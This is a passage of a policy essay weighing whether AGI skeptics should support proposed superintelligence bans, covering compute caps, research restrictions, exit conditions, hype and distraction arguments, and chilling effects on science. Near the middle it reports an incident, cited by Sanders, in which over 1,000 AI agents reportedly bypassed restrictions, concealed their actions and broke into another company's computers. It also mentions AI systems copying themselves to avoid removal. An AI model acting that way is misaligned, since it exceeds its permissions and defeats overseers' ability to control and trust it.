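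Under the draft treaty, anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. That exempts hobbyists, but it covers three eight-chip servers in one university building and, in the draft's list of examples, "every supercomputer". The draft exempts clusters just under the limit because they would need about two years at full capacity to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries in the treaty would also need authorisation to sell countries outside it any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, whether or not it is for AI.

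Aguirre's cap is much looser. When he proposed it in March 2025, it was above every system anyone had trained. He would require companies to report training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a rule that would have covered GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3. He expects most of the industry to keep making what he calls Tool AI, which includes narrow systems, passive ones that only answer questions, and general ones below expert level. He says people may "lose surprisingly little", though he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer.

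This cap is tighter than it looks, for two reasons. First, if a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, he counts the large model's training towards the small one's total, so a program that runs on a laptop could be over the cap. Second, Grok 4 used half the training compute he allows, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models would pass his cap about six months after Grok 4. Some may have done so already, though companies publish few figures.

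Regulators can also lower a cap. Miotti expected them to lower his over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. If regulators cut a cap of 10²⁴ at that rate, it would be about 1.5 × 10²⁰ after eight years, and AlphaFold would exceed it.

This matters for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, because ordinary AI would still get more efficient. A regulator who believes in AGI would treat every such gain as a reason to tighten the law, so the restrictions could grow every year without any danger to justify them. *How to Catch a GPU*, however, lists a looser cap under Miotti's name, 10²⁷, which is a thousand times his 2023 figure and apparently comes from a later plan. Drafters plainly don't know where the danger begins, and MIRI describes its own numbers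 as guesses.

### A ban on research topics

To stop better algorithms from undermining the cap, MIRI's draft also restricts research. It lists five subjects:

- better methods for creating leading AI models, including more efficient ones;
- ways to spread training across many sites or run it on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
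- better designs for AI chips.

An international agency would class each project as banned or controlled, which means monitored. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned work.

Every item on the list would apply even if AGI were impossible. A method that halves the cost of training a translation program improves efficiency, so it could fall under the first item. The third item is a particular problem for skeptics, because it would restrict the field of those who consider language models a dead end and are working on something other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" but accept that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI. Aguirre has no comparable list of subjects and would forbid only certain kinds of dangerous system, such as those that replicate themselves or are designed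 to escape confinement.

### The cheap ban comes too late

A skeptic could respond by supporting a ban only on AGI itself, with no limits on chips, training or research. She would lose almost nothing under that ban if she is right that AGI is impossible, but it would take effect only after somebody had built the system she wanted protection from.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so a law against going over it wouldn't help him, and Scher thinks he should brake now. Acting early is also less intrusive. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous model, governments can restrict training and let people use the models that exist. Once someone has, governments would have to police use too.

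In the break-even rule, the late ban has a tiny cost *C*, but it also prevents only a tiny share *r* of the loss *L*. Suppose it costs a hundredth as much as an early ban and prevents a hundredth as much of the loss. The break-even probability, *C*/(*rL*), is then the same for both, so the late ban's lower cost doesn't make it better insurance.

The ban might still do some good by deterring investors, who may not want to put billions into a product that would become illegal once it worked. A skeptic could count that as a gain, since she thinks the money would be wasted. But the ban would do little to deter companies that believe they can stop just short of AGI or persuade a court that their system isn't AGI, and it wouldn't deter developers who don't know what their system can do.

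Most of the intermediate options that forbid less also protect less. Aguirre concedes that a computing cap is unlikely to prevent a dangerously disruptive AGI "unless it is quite low", and his own cap isn't low. He relies on liability and licensing for AGI and uses the cap mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence. MIRI's cap is low, so it would forbid training models like some already in everyday use.

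Exemptions could reduce how much useful work the ban forbids. MIRI's draft lets the agency exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above the cap. This would help a hospital with a good case and time to make it. But in one version two-thirds of a 15-member council must approve each exemption, and in the other either the United States or China can veto it. Exemptions would be hardest to get for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything people will use it for.

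### Rules that tighten later

A more promising option is a law that imposes few restrictions until an AI passes certain tests, then tightens automatically. For example, the law could ban further scaling only once a system has shown that it can run an AI research project from start to finish, or copy itself to other computers and avoid removal. If AGI is impossible and the tests are well chosen, no system will pass, and little will be lost beyond the cost of testing. Aguirre's licensing tiers work partly like this, although his ratings are loose enough that ordinary products might trigger the stricter rules.

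The law protects people only if there is enough time between an AI system passing the test and AI becoming dangerous. Several years would be enough, but if a single large training run closes the gap, the law would take effect as late as a ban on achieved AGI. Enacting it in advance at least avoids the delay of legislating after a system passes the test.

MIRI advises against a similar path, in which countries take smaller steps first and keep the option of a shutdown, because it isn't confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues add that waiting would make a later halt harder to verify, since AI chips would spread to more places and governments would have time to build secret facilities. They include a staged plan that starts with transparency measures, but they offer it because governments aren't yet willing to do more.

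These are good reasons for someone who thinks AGI is near, but they are weaker for a skeptic, who expects the tests never to trigger a ban and sees little harm in waiting. She would get less protection than MIRI wants her to have, but she would also give up much less, and for someone with a low *p* that may be the better choice. The main risk to her is a badly chosen test. If the law had used ARC-AGI-3 as its trigger, for example, this year's jump in scores might have put her under a ban she considers baseless. The tests should therefore measure the ability to do specific harm, such as taking over a well-defended network, and not general cleverness.

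### When would the ban end?

Advocates usually describe the ban as temporary. Under the Statement, it lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and the public backs it. These conditions would be hard to meet if superintelligence is impossible. Scientists who think nobody can build it can't agree that it "will be done safely", and nobody could demonstrate control over a system that can't exist. A regulator also seems unlikely to lift the ban on the grounds that an impossible machine is safe.

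The other proposals have the same gap. Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap once it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. If nobody can build them, that evidence can't exist. Aguirre would let the agency raise his cap if doing so is safe, and suggests provable guarantees as the standard. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a field of safety research with years of success and agreement that its methods work on superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters as it leaves.

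None of these drafts has a provision for ending the ban if scientists conclude that superintelligence can't be built. The ban might also keep them from reaching that conclusion. The most convincing evidence would be years of ever larger training runs that stopped producing improvements, and a cap forbids those runs. Researchers could still look for theoretical proofs or study smaller models, but the ban's advocates could always reply that the next tenfold increase might have produced superintelligence.

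The cost of a permanent ban again depends on what triggers it. If the ban applies only once AGI is achieved, it costs a skeptic who is right almost nothing. A permanent cap on computing costs something every year. If that annual cost is constant and future costs are discounted by 3% a year, the present cost of a permanent cap is about 33 times the annual cost, compared with less than five times for a five-year cap. The permanent cap is therefore about seven times as expensive, even before regulators lower it. It protects people for longer if AGI is possible, but it doesn't benefit a skeptic who is right.

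Legislators can repeal a law without waiting for its exit condition, and MIRI's draft has countries meet every three years to review the treaty. But to end the ban, the agency and the governments that set it up would have to admit that they had guarded against nothing. A skeptic could ask for the text to include another exit condition, met by a consensus that superintelligence is infeasible, and an expiry date, after which the ban ends unless legislators vote to renew it. Even then the ban might not end, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years and its members then extended it indefinitely. Advocates would object that the ban might lapse just as the danger arrived, but legislators who saw the danger coming could renew it.

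Stuart Russell reads the Statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban, which offers a reply to these worries. In Hardin's launch release, he adds that the technology's own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. On his reading, the Statement resembles the rule that lets a regulator refuse a new medicine its maker hasn't shown to be safe, which nobody calls a ban on drugs.

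The comparison is fair for the first exit condition, except that a drug company can meet the regulator's standard by running its own trials, while a developer can't produce a broad scientific consensus. Public buy-in isn't a test of safety, because the public could refuse a system that every expert considered safe. Russell's version is milder than the text he signed, and a skeptic who likes it should ask for a law that follows his version.

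She would also have to ask which systems need the safety case. A requirement that covers only actual superintelligence wouldn't burden her, but it would come too late, since a developer may not know what it has built. If the requirement also covers suspected steps towards superintelligence, it would burden ordinary AI, as Tegmark's proposal would. Russell's evidence for the danger is what developers say about their own technology.

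## Judge whether the ban would spread hype and distract regulators

Many skeptics treat developers' warnings about their own technology as a kind of advertising, because a company that says its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. These skeptics expect a law against AGI to help the companies that sell AI, because people would take it as official confirmation that AGI is real and close. They also expect lawmakers to work on regulating an imaginary machine instead of addressing discrimination, working conditions, surveillance and fraud.

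Both harms weaken the case for the ban as cheap insurance, because people would suffer them even if AGI is impossible. The hype would probably do the most damage in that case, because everyone who believed it would be wrong.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, made both complaints long before Congress had a ban to consider. She, Bender and others wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. When FLI asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, they replied within days through DAIR (2023). They agreed with parts of FLI's letter, including its call for ways to tell real media from synthetic. But they objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which they thought deceive people into believing that a sentient being produces the text. On their view, people then trust chatbots too much and blame the software for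 harm its makers caused, so hype does damage even if it never reaches investors.

They also complained that the letter addressed none of the existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' output.

In recent interviews, Gebru puts more weight on who writes the rules. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that oversight ends up serving the companies it should restrain. The ITWeb column *We need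 AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that companies can capture regulation without writing every rule, if they influence which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru also told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines leaves algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions in the background.

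Bender and Hanna (2025) said less about the Statement on Superintelligence itself, giving it a few sentences near the end of *Drag It All To Hell*, a podcast episode they recorded days after the statement came out. Bender guessed that FLI was feeling neglected by the media and wanted attention, which is more a jibe than an argument. The rest of the episode makes clear that they would rather discuss medical software that plays down the symptoms of women and ethnic minorities, a San Francisco chatbot that gave people living in vehicles wrong answers about a parking ban, and police microphones that listen for "human distress".

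### What alarming headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

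Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
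| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Of these numbers, only the fall of 0.42 in the second study fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

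The top row of the table is more favorable to the critics. Five frightening headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the result held in both studies. So alarm does seem to make AI look more powerful, as Gebru and her colleagues said it would, though it doesn't make readers care less about present harms. The effect is modest, and people can believe AI is dangerous without wanting to buy it or invest in it.

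The experiment's results are easy to overstate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was just as categorical when she announced her paper online, and so is the paper's title. In a University of Zurich press release she made a weaker claim, that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. The weaker claim is right, because a participant can rate every harm 9 out of 10, but the chair of a Senate committee doesn't have time to give every bill a hearing. Participants also answered after one short batch of headlines, and years of such coverage might affect them differently.

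The experiment also didn't measure what legislators or investors do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, says the experiment is evidence against distraction among individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The headlines also described dangers rather than a law. A reader who dismisses a newspaper's warning might still think Congress wouldn't ban something without good reason.

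### Who profits from the hype

Investors matter more than newspaper readers in one respect, because they pay for the data centres. *The AGI Mythology* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the claim that AGI will transform society as central to the companies' pitch for investment. Fortune (2025) reported that predictions of AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. Hanna and Bender open their essay on AGI with a promise, made at the announcement of an AI infrastructure investment in January 2025, that AGI was "coming very, very soon".

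Those are promises from people with something to sell. Opponents of the technology are proposing the ban, so it would add to the hype only if warnings impress investors and officials in the same way. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says they do, because "boosters" and "doomers" both proclaim the technology's awesome power and journalists believe both too readily.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that campaigners who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up instead. By announcing that language models would soon change the world, he says, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on these models. He suggests this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and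 for drones with no human in the loop.

Marcus's story is plausible, but he offers little evidence of causation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of existential risk increases investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed other people. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper still seems right on this point, although finding no evidence of an effect is weaker than showing that there is none.

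OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's 2024 bill on the largest AI models, which was much milder than a ban. If legal restrictions were good advertising, the companies would presumably have welcomed it. Gebru herself says the companies lobby for self-regulation. Her account is consistent with their opposition to the bill if the companies benefit from talk of AGI but would be hurt by legal restrictions.

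This makes the hype objection weaker against a ban that passes and stronger against one that fails. An enacted ban would cost companies far more than the publicity is worth, but a failed campaign would leave them with the publicity and no restrictions. The break-even rule can take account of this. Let *q* be the chance that the ban becomes law, *H* the harm from hype that the campaign causes either way, and *C* the costs that arise only if the ban passes. Campaigning for the ban is then worthwhile if:

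*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *H*/*q*

If the ban has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, the hype counts twenty times as much as it would if the ban were certain to pass. The ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar currently faces long odds in Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. But *H* covers only the hype that the campaign adds to the companies' own, which may be very little, because Altman already gets attention without a senator's help.

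### What legislators write into the law

The text of a bill can also spread hype. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a separate bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with a finding that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. The official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), lists the warnings, including Musk's claim that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

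These forecasts are threats to workers, but an investor could read them as an estimate of the market's size. Congress would only be recording that Musk and Amodei made them, but many readers would think it was endorsing them. A skeptic could reasonably refuse to support a bill that presents executives' forecasts as findings.

The definition of superintelligence carries a similar risk. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the ban, counts a system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if a developer could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

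The first test is much easier to meet than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a system to significantly outperform everyone at essentially everything. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If a court found that Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks, the US government would have officially declared a chatbot superintelligent. That would be disastrous for OpenAI's business, but it would also confirm the belief that skeptics most want to dispel. The second test carries less of this risk because a skeptic expects no system to pass it. However, "undermining" a government is vague enough to cover a good disinformation tool.

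A legislature can avoid these effects, because it can prohibit something without claiming that it is about to happen. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and few people conclude from those laws that cloned babies will be born soon. The Statement asks for a prohibition without predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and a law could do the same. It could say that several companies have announced that they aim to build superintelligence, that experts disagree about whether they can, and that the legislature takes no position.

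Campaigners are less restrained than the Statement, because urgency wins votes. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "superintelligence is arriving", Representative Yassamin Ansari responded the same day that Congress must ban it and "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was taking an executive at his word about his own product, which is what Gebru objects to. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina* reports Gebru's view that politicians act on press releases without consulting experts, that the time between a technical announcement and a Sanders bill keeps shrinking, and that the haste produces badly drafted laws.

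The timing of the ban partly supports her view. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement on the website of Sanders's office, described the legislation as "forthcoming", and they unveiled the bill almost three weeks later. But Sanders also cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reportedly bypassed restrictions, tried to hide what they had done and got into another company's computers. A skeptic can take that seriously without believing in AGI, because badly supervised software that breaks into computers is a problem however intelligent it is.

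### An analogy with laws against chemtrails

Two American states have already passed laws amid fears of "chemtrails". Believers think the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed in secret to control the weather or harm the public. Atmospheric scientists overwhelmingly reject this and explain the trails as condensation from engine exhaust. The laws are only an analogy for an AGI ban, but they give some idea of what a law does in practice when the thing people fear isn't, on the evidence, happening.

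Tennessee's 2024 law forbids anyone to release chemicals, substances or apparatus into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". The law does not mention chemtrails. Florida passed a similar ban in 2025 and made violations a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Its sponsor, state senator Ileana Garcia, said senators regularly received complaints about condensation trails.

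Florida's law also requires public airports to tell the state transport department every month about any aircraft equipped for weather modification. An airport that doesn't comply can lose state funding. The state's environmental department has to provide an email address and an online form where residents can report suspected violations. Even if nobody is spraying anything, airport staff have to file the reports and officials have to deal with the complaints.

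Both laws ban a real activity, cloud seeding. Operators release particles, usually of silver iodide, into suitable clouds so that ice forms around them and more snow or rain falls. Several states, including Utah and Idaho, use it to increase their water supply. Florida licensed weather modification until its 2025 law banned it. Neither state had much cloud seeding, so the bans did little immediate harm, but a farmer or water company there can't try it in a future drought. The laws would also stop outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, an idea that some scientists want to study and others oppose.

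A ban on an imaginary activity can still restrict a related real one and create paperwork for people who do neither. It may also encourage the false belief behind it. Someone who already suspects that planes are spraying chemicals could easily take a state hotline as proof, though we would need surveys from before and after the laws to know whether many people did. The words "express purpose" at least limit the damage by letting airlines keep flying, since their pilots aren't trying to change the weather.

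A ban on AGI differs from a ban on chemtrails in several ways, and the differences don't all favour the same side. AI companies openly say that they are trying to build AGI, so a legislator who bans it is responding to a declared plan, whereas the people accused of spraying chemtrails deny doing so. Scientists can test the claim that chemtrails exist by sampling the air, but they can't sample a future machine. Expert opinion on AGI is divided, which makes a ban on it far more defensible than a ban on chemtrails.

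Other differences make the AI case worse. Taking AGI seriously can raise AI companies' share prices, whereas no company sells chemtrails. The real activity closest to the banned one is also far larger, since hundreds of millions of people use AI systems and almost nobody in Florida seeded clouds. Finally, the computing limits in the proposed AGI bans apply regardless of intent, as if Florida had restricted every plane above a certain size.

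### Whether bans crowd out other AI laws

The distraction argument became prominent in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both. People can, but legislators have limited time, so the useful evidence is which laws they have passed.

Swoboda and colleagues look at California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could be just as disruptive. This shows that a politician can deal with present harms during a debate about catastrophic ones. But the catastrophic-risk bill failed, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when such a bill succeeds.

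The following year is a better test. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed one law on catastrophic risks from leading AI models and, two weeks later, another on companion chatbots. The same legislature passed both in the same session, so the first evidently didn't displace the second. Neither law banned superintelligence, though, and a ban would have provoked a bigger fight and taken more time.

A ban would displace little in Congress. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that lawmakers had done little to rein in the industry and had struggled to agree on far less sweeping rules. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* quotes JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, as saying that the only protections in place were voluntary. It also quotes the journalist Eric Michael Garcia, who complained of "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and employment, and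 recalled that Republicans had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

A bill unveiled in September 2026 can't have caused years of earlier inaction. Critics could answer that talk of superintelligence is much older and may have distracted regulators all along. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that many members of Congress don't want to regulate AI at all, as the attempt to override state laws suggests. Dropping the ban wouldn't persuade them to regulate AI to prevent discrimination or protect privacy.

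Sanders's own record also counts against a strict trade-off. In 2026, he proposed a data centre bill in March, a tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a sovereign wealth fund in June, and the ban in September. His concern about superintelligence hasn't stopped him working on money and jobs. None of these bills has become law, so they show only where one senator puts his effort, not what Congress would do.

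Some present harms also fall to officials who have no say over superintelligence. Bender and Hanna's podcast shares good news from Los Angeles County, where officials moved to limit how the sheriff's department uses licence-plate cameras after the news site CalMatters reported that local police had shared the data with immigration agencies. County supervisors can do that whether or not Congress is debating superintelligence. The risk of distraction is greatest where the same few people would have to handle both subjects, as in a federal agency with a small technical staff. The ban would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose first job would be to write safety rules and review processes for advanced AI. If it hired most of the government's AI experts, fewer would be left to investigate biased hiring software.

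Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. Their example is cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, which matters a great deal for present harms but may do nothing about existential ones. They also say that politicians could in principle propose rules that bind companies only once AI reaches certain abilities, though they saw no sign of this in 2024. A law that stays mild until a system passes a test for dangerous abilities would be a rule of this kind. Such a law is otherwise one of the better options for a skeptic, but if AGI is impossible, companies could point to it for decades as proof that AI is regulated while it required almost nothing of them. A skeptic who prefers such a law should therefore insist on rules for present harms that apply from the first day.

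A shared coalition could help to pass both, because people who distrust AI companies for different reasons can vote for the same bill. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September 2026 alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, and few other issues would bring them together. The coalition could also build on public concern about AI's effect on the environment. In a poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

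But a coalition that broad may agree on little besides a ban. Its members might split as soon as someone proposed a rule on discriminatory algorithms or the use of AI in policing, so its leaders would be tempted to avoid those subjects. A skeptic whose main concern is present harms has some bargaining power, because her endorsement would be unexpected and advocates of a ban want it for that reason. Before she gives it, she can ask which bills on present harms they will support in return, and whether they will do so before the ban comes to a vote.

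## Estimate what research would be lost

An AGI ban can reduce research in two ways. It stops the projects it forbids, and it deters people from legal projects, which lawyers call a chilling effect. If AGI is impossible, the skeptic gets nothing in return for either loss, and some of the lost work might have produced cheaper translation software or a better theory of memory.

A ban can also lead people to abandon research that is still legal but close to the banned subject. This loss is harder to estimate than the loss of the banned research, and it could be larger. Suppose there is ten times as much of this nearby research as banned research. If people abandon a tenth of it, the two losses are equal.

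### How a ban affects legal research

Researchers may not know whether a project is legal. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI restricts training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". A graduate student who finds a way to make a small model reason better can't tell whether the gain is significant, particularly if she thinks superintelligence is impossible. She could ask the agency's Research Controls division, which answers such questions, but the agency can change the definitions later.

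Good faith might not protect her either. *The problem with defining an AGI*, an essay on Substack, points out that American export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. It argues that the same logic applies to AGI, and that a ban has to cover the precursors of dangerous systems.

Her university's lawyers have good reason to be more cautious than the law requires. They would be in serious trouble if they approved an illegal project, but would rarely find out what discoveries were lost if they blocked a legal one. Funders also have reason to be cautious, since they can usually find another project with no legal risk. MIRI's drafts forbid people to fund, host, supervise or publish banned research, so everyone involved has to be careful. If a borderline project needs a funder, a lawyer, a supervisor, a computing centre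 and a journal, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the project has only a 59% chance of going ahead.

A limit that falls over time makes long projects risky. If regulators cut a computing limit by two-thirds each year, a laboratory that starts at a tenth of the limit and never increases its computing will exceed it in just over two years, which is less time than most doctorates take.

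Limits on publishing harm research in a different way, because scientists build on each other's papers and need their own to get jobs. Scher and colleagues would have each country set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted methods. They cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as a precedent for controlling research. The act lets American agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of these orders for patents related to cryptography. A researcher who expects such an order can avoid it by choosing another subject, and nobody will record the research that was given up.

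### When the chill is intended

Some advocates of a ban want it to have a chilling effect on research. The LessWrong post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* discusses how a government could ban research aimed at systems more capable in general than humanity. Its author, who admits to knowing "roughly nothing about policy", doesn't require the ban to be strictly enforceable. The author argues that making the research illegal would slow it even if people could evade the law, because researchers generally want to work on ideas they can publish, and want society to see their work as good or at least harmless. The post suggests that the research might also be chilled if the FBI felt it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, even if agents had to charge people with some loosely related crime.

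The post is right about what motivates researchers, and this is the problem for a skeptic. Unlike a statute, a stigma has no text that people can read and argue about, and its limits are unclear. If agents look for loosely related crimes, a researcher can't learn whether she is safe by reading the statute. The post also concedes that the definition of AGI would have to be broad enough to include a general-purpose AI scientist, even if its developers call it a mere tool.

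MIRI argues in more detail for restricting research, and presents the restriction as a regrettable necessity. *Why a research ban?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It argues that if another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need far more onerous measures to stop them, and those measures would fail sooner. The page calls this "very bad news, and not what we wish were true".

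Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for doing it here:

- **Steady progress.** As algorithms improve, the size of chip cluster that inspectors have to watch would fall about threefold a year. Starting from MIRI's limit of 16 H100 chips, they would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers.
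- **Sudden jumps.** By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning.
- **Other approaches.** A method unlike today's deep learning might need far less computing, and a cap on computing would then do little to stop it.

This reasoning is sound if you accept that AGI is dangerous. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP now, roughly half of what xAI used for Grok 4. A ban might slow this progress, since developers test many new methods on large runs, but it probably wouldn't stop it.

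The skeptic can still ask for a ban without the research restrictions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that limits on large training runs would by themselves be "a solid start". These limits alone would protect her for fewer years, so *r*, the share of the loss that the ban prevents, would be smaller. But she would avoid the part of the treaty that does the most damage to science if AGI is impossible.

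*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also estimates that making it illegal to publish better algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company. This is a guess, but deterring even a much smaller share would take frightening penalties, which would also frighten people whose work is close to what the law bans. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers in "adjacent areas", and auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted ones. They say they want non-invasive checks, but a scientist who would rather not explain her work to foreign officials can move to a safer field.

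### What each skeptic has to lose

Skeptics would lose very different amounts, depending on what they work on and which trigger the law uses.

| Skeptic | Cap on computing | Ban on aiming at AGI | Ban on research topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks scaled-up language models are a dead end | Little, unless she uses new ones | Nothing, unless she seeks AGI another way | Depends on her own field |
| Works towards human-level AI by other methods | Little while the models are small | Possibly the whole programme | A great deal |
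| Builds computer models of the human mind | Little | Little, if her stated aim is to explain people | Possibly her main method |
| Uses general models for a specialised job | Newer models | Nothing | Better versions of her tools |

Someone who considers language models a dead end gives up fairly little by supporting a cap on computing. If she is right, larger models won't bring AGI, and the money might go to something she prefers. But she should check how much she relies on language models. A historian who uses a chatbot to transcribe old handwriting benefits from better models even if none becomes intelligent.

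Yann LeCun has more at stake. He rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, but he expects machines to eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent. He has proposed another route, in which a model learns to predict how the world behaves and uses its predictions to plan. He dislikes the term "AGI", but his goal fits the usual definition, so a ban based on researchers' aims could apply to him. He could describe the goal differently from now on, but investigators would find years of public talks about it.

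The research restrictions would probably cover him too, since MIRI supports them partly because another approach might succeed. The case for restricting his alternative would grow stronger as it looked more promising.

The most surprising loss may be in cognitive science. Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues, who claim to have proved that AGI is infeasible, want to use AI as a theoretical tool for understanding the mind. They and others in their field write programs that represent a theory of how people remember or reason, then compare the results with human behaviour. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the shorter of MIRI's two, restricts all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". Read literally, that includes research using a small symbolic model of how children learn to count.

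The longer draft is narrower. Scher and colleagues would restrict other approaches only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But the candidates they name include brain-inspired AI, connectomics, which maps the wiring of brains, and "GOFAI", the rule-based programs of early AI. Their exemption for research on specific applications may not help a cognitive scientist, because a theory of general reasoning isn't an application. A sensible agency would leave most of her models alone, or at worst monitor them. But she would still depend on people who take AGI seriously to decide that her theory of the mind wasn't powerful enough to be dangerous.

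### American stem-cell research after 2001

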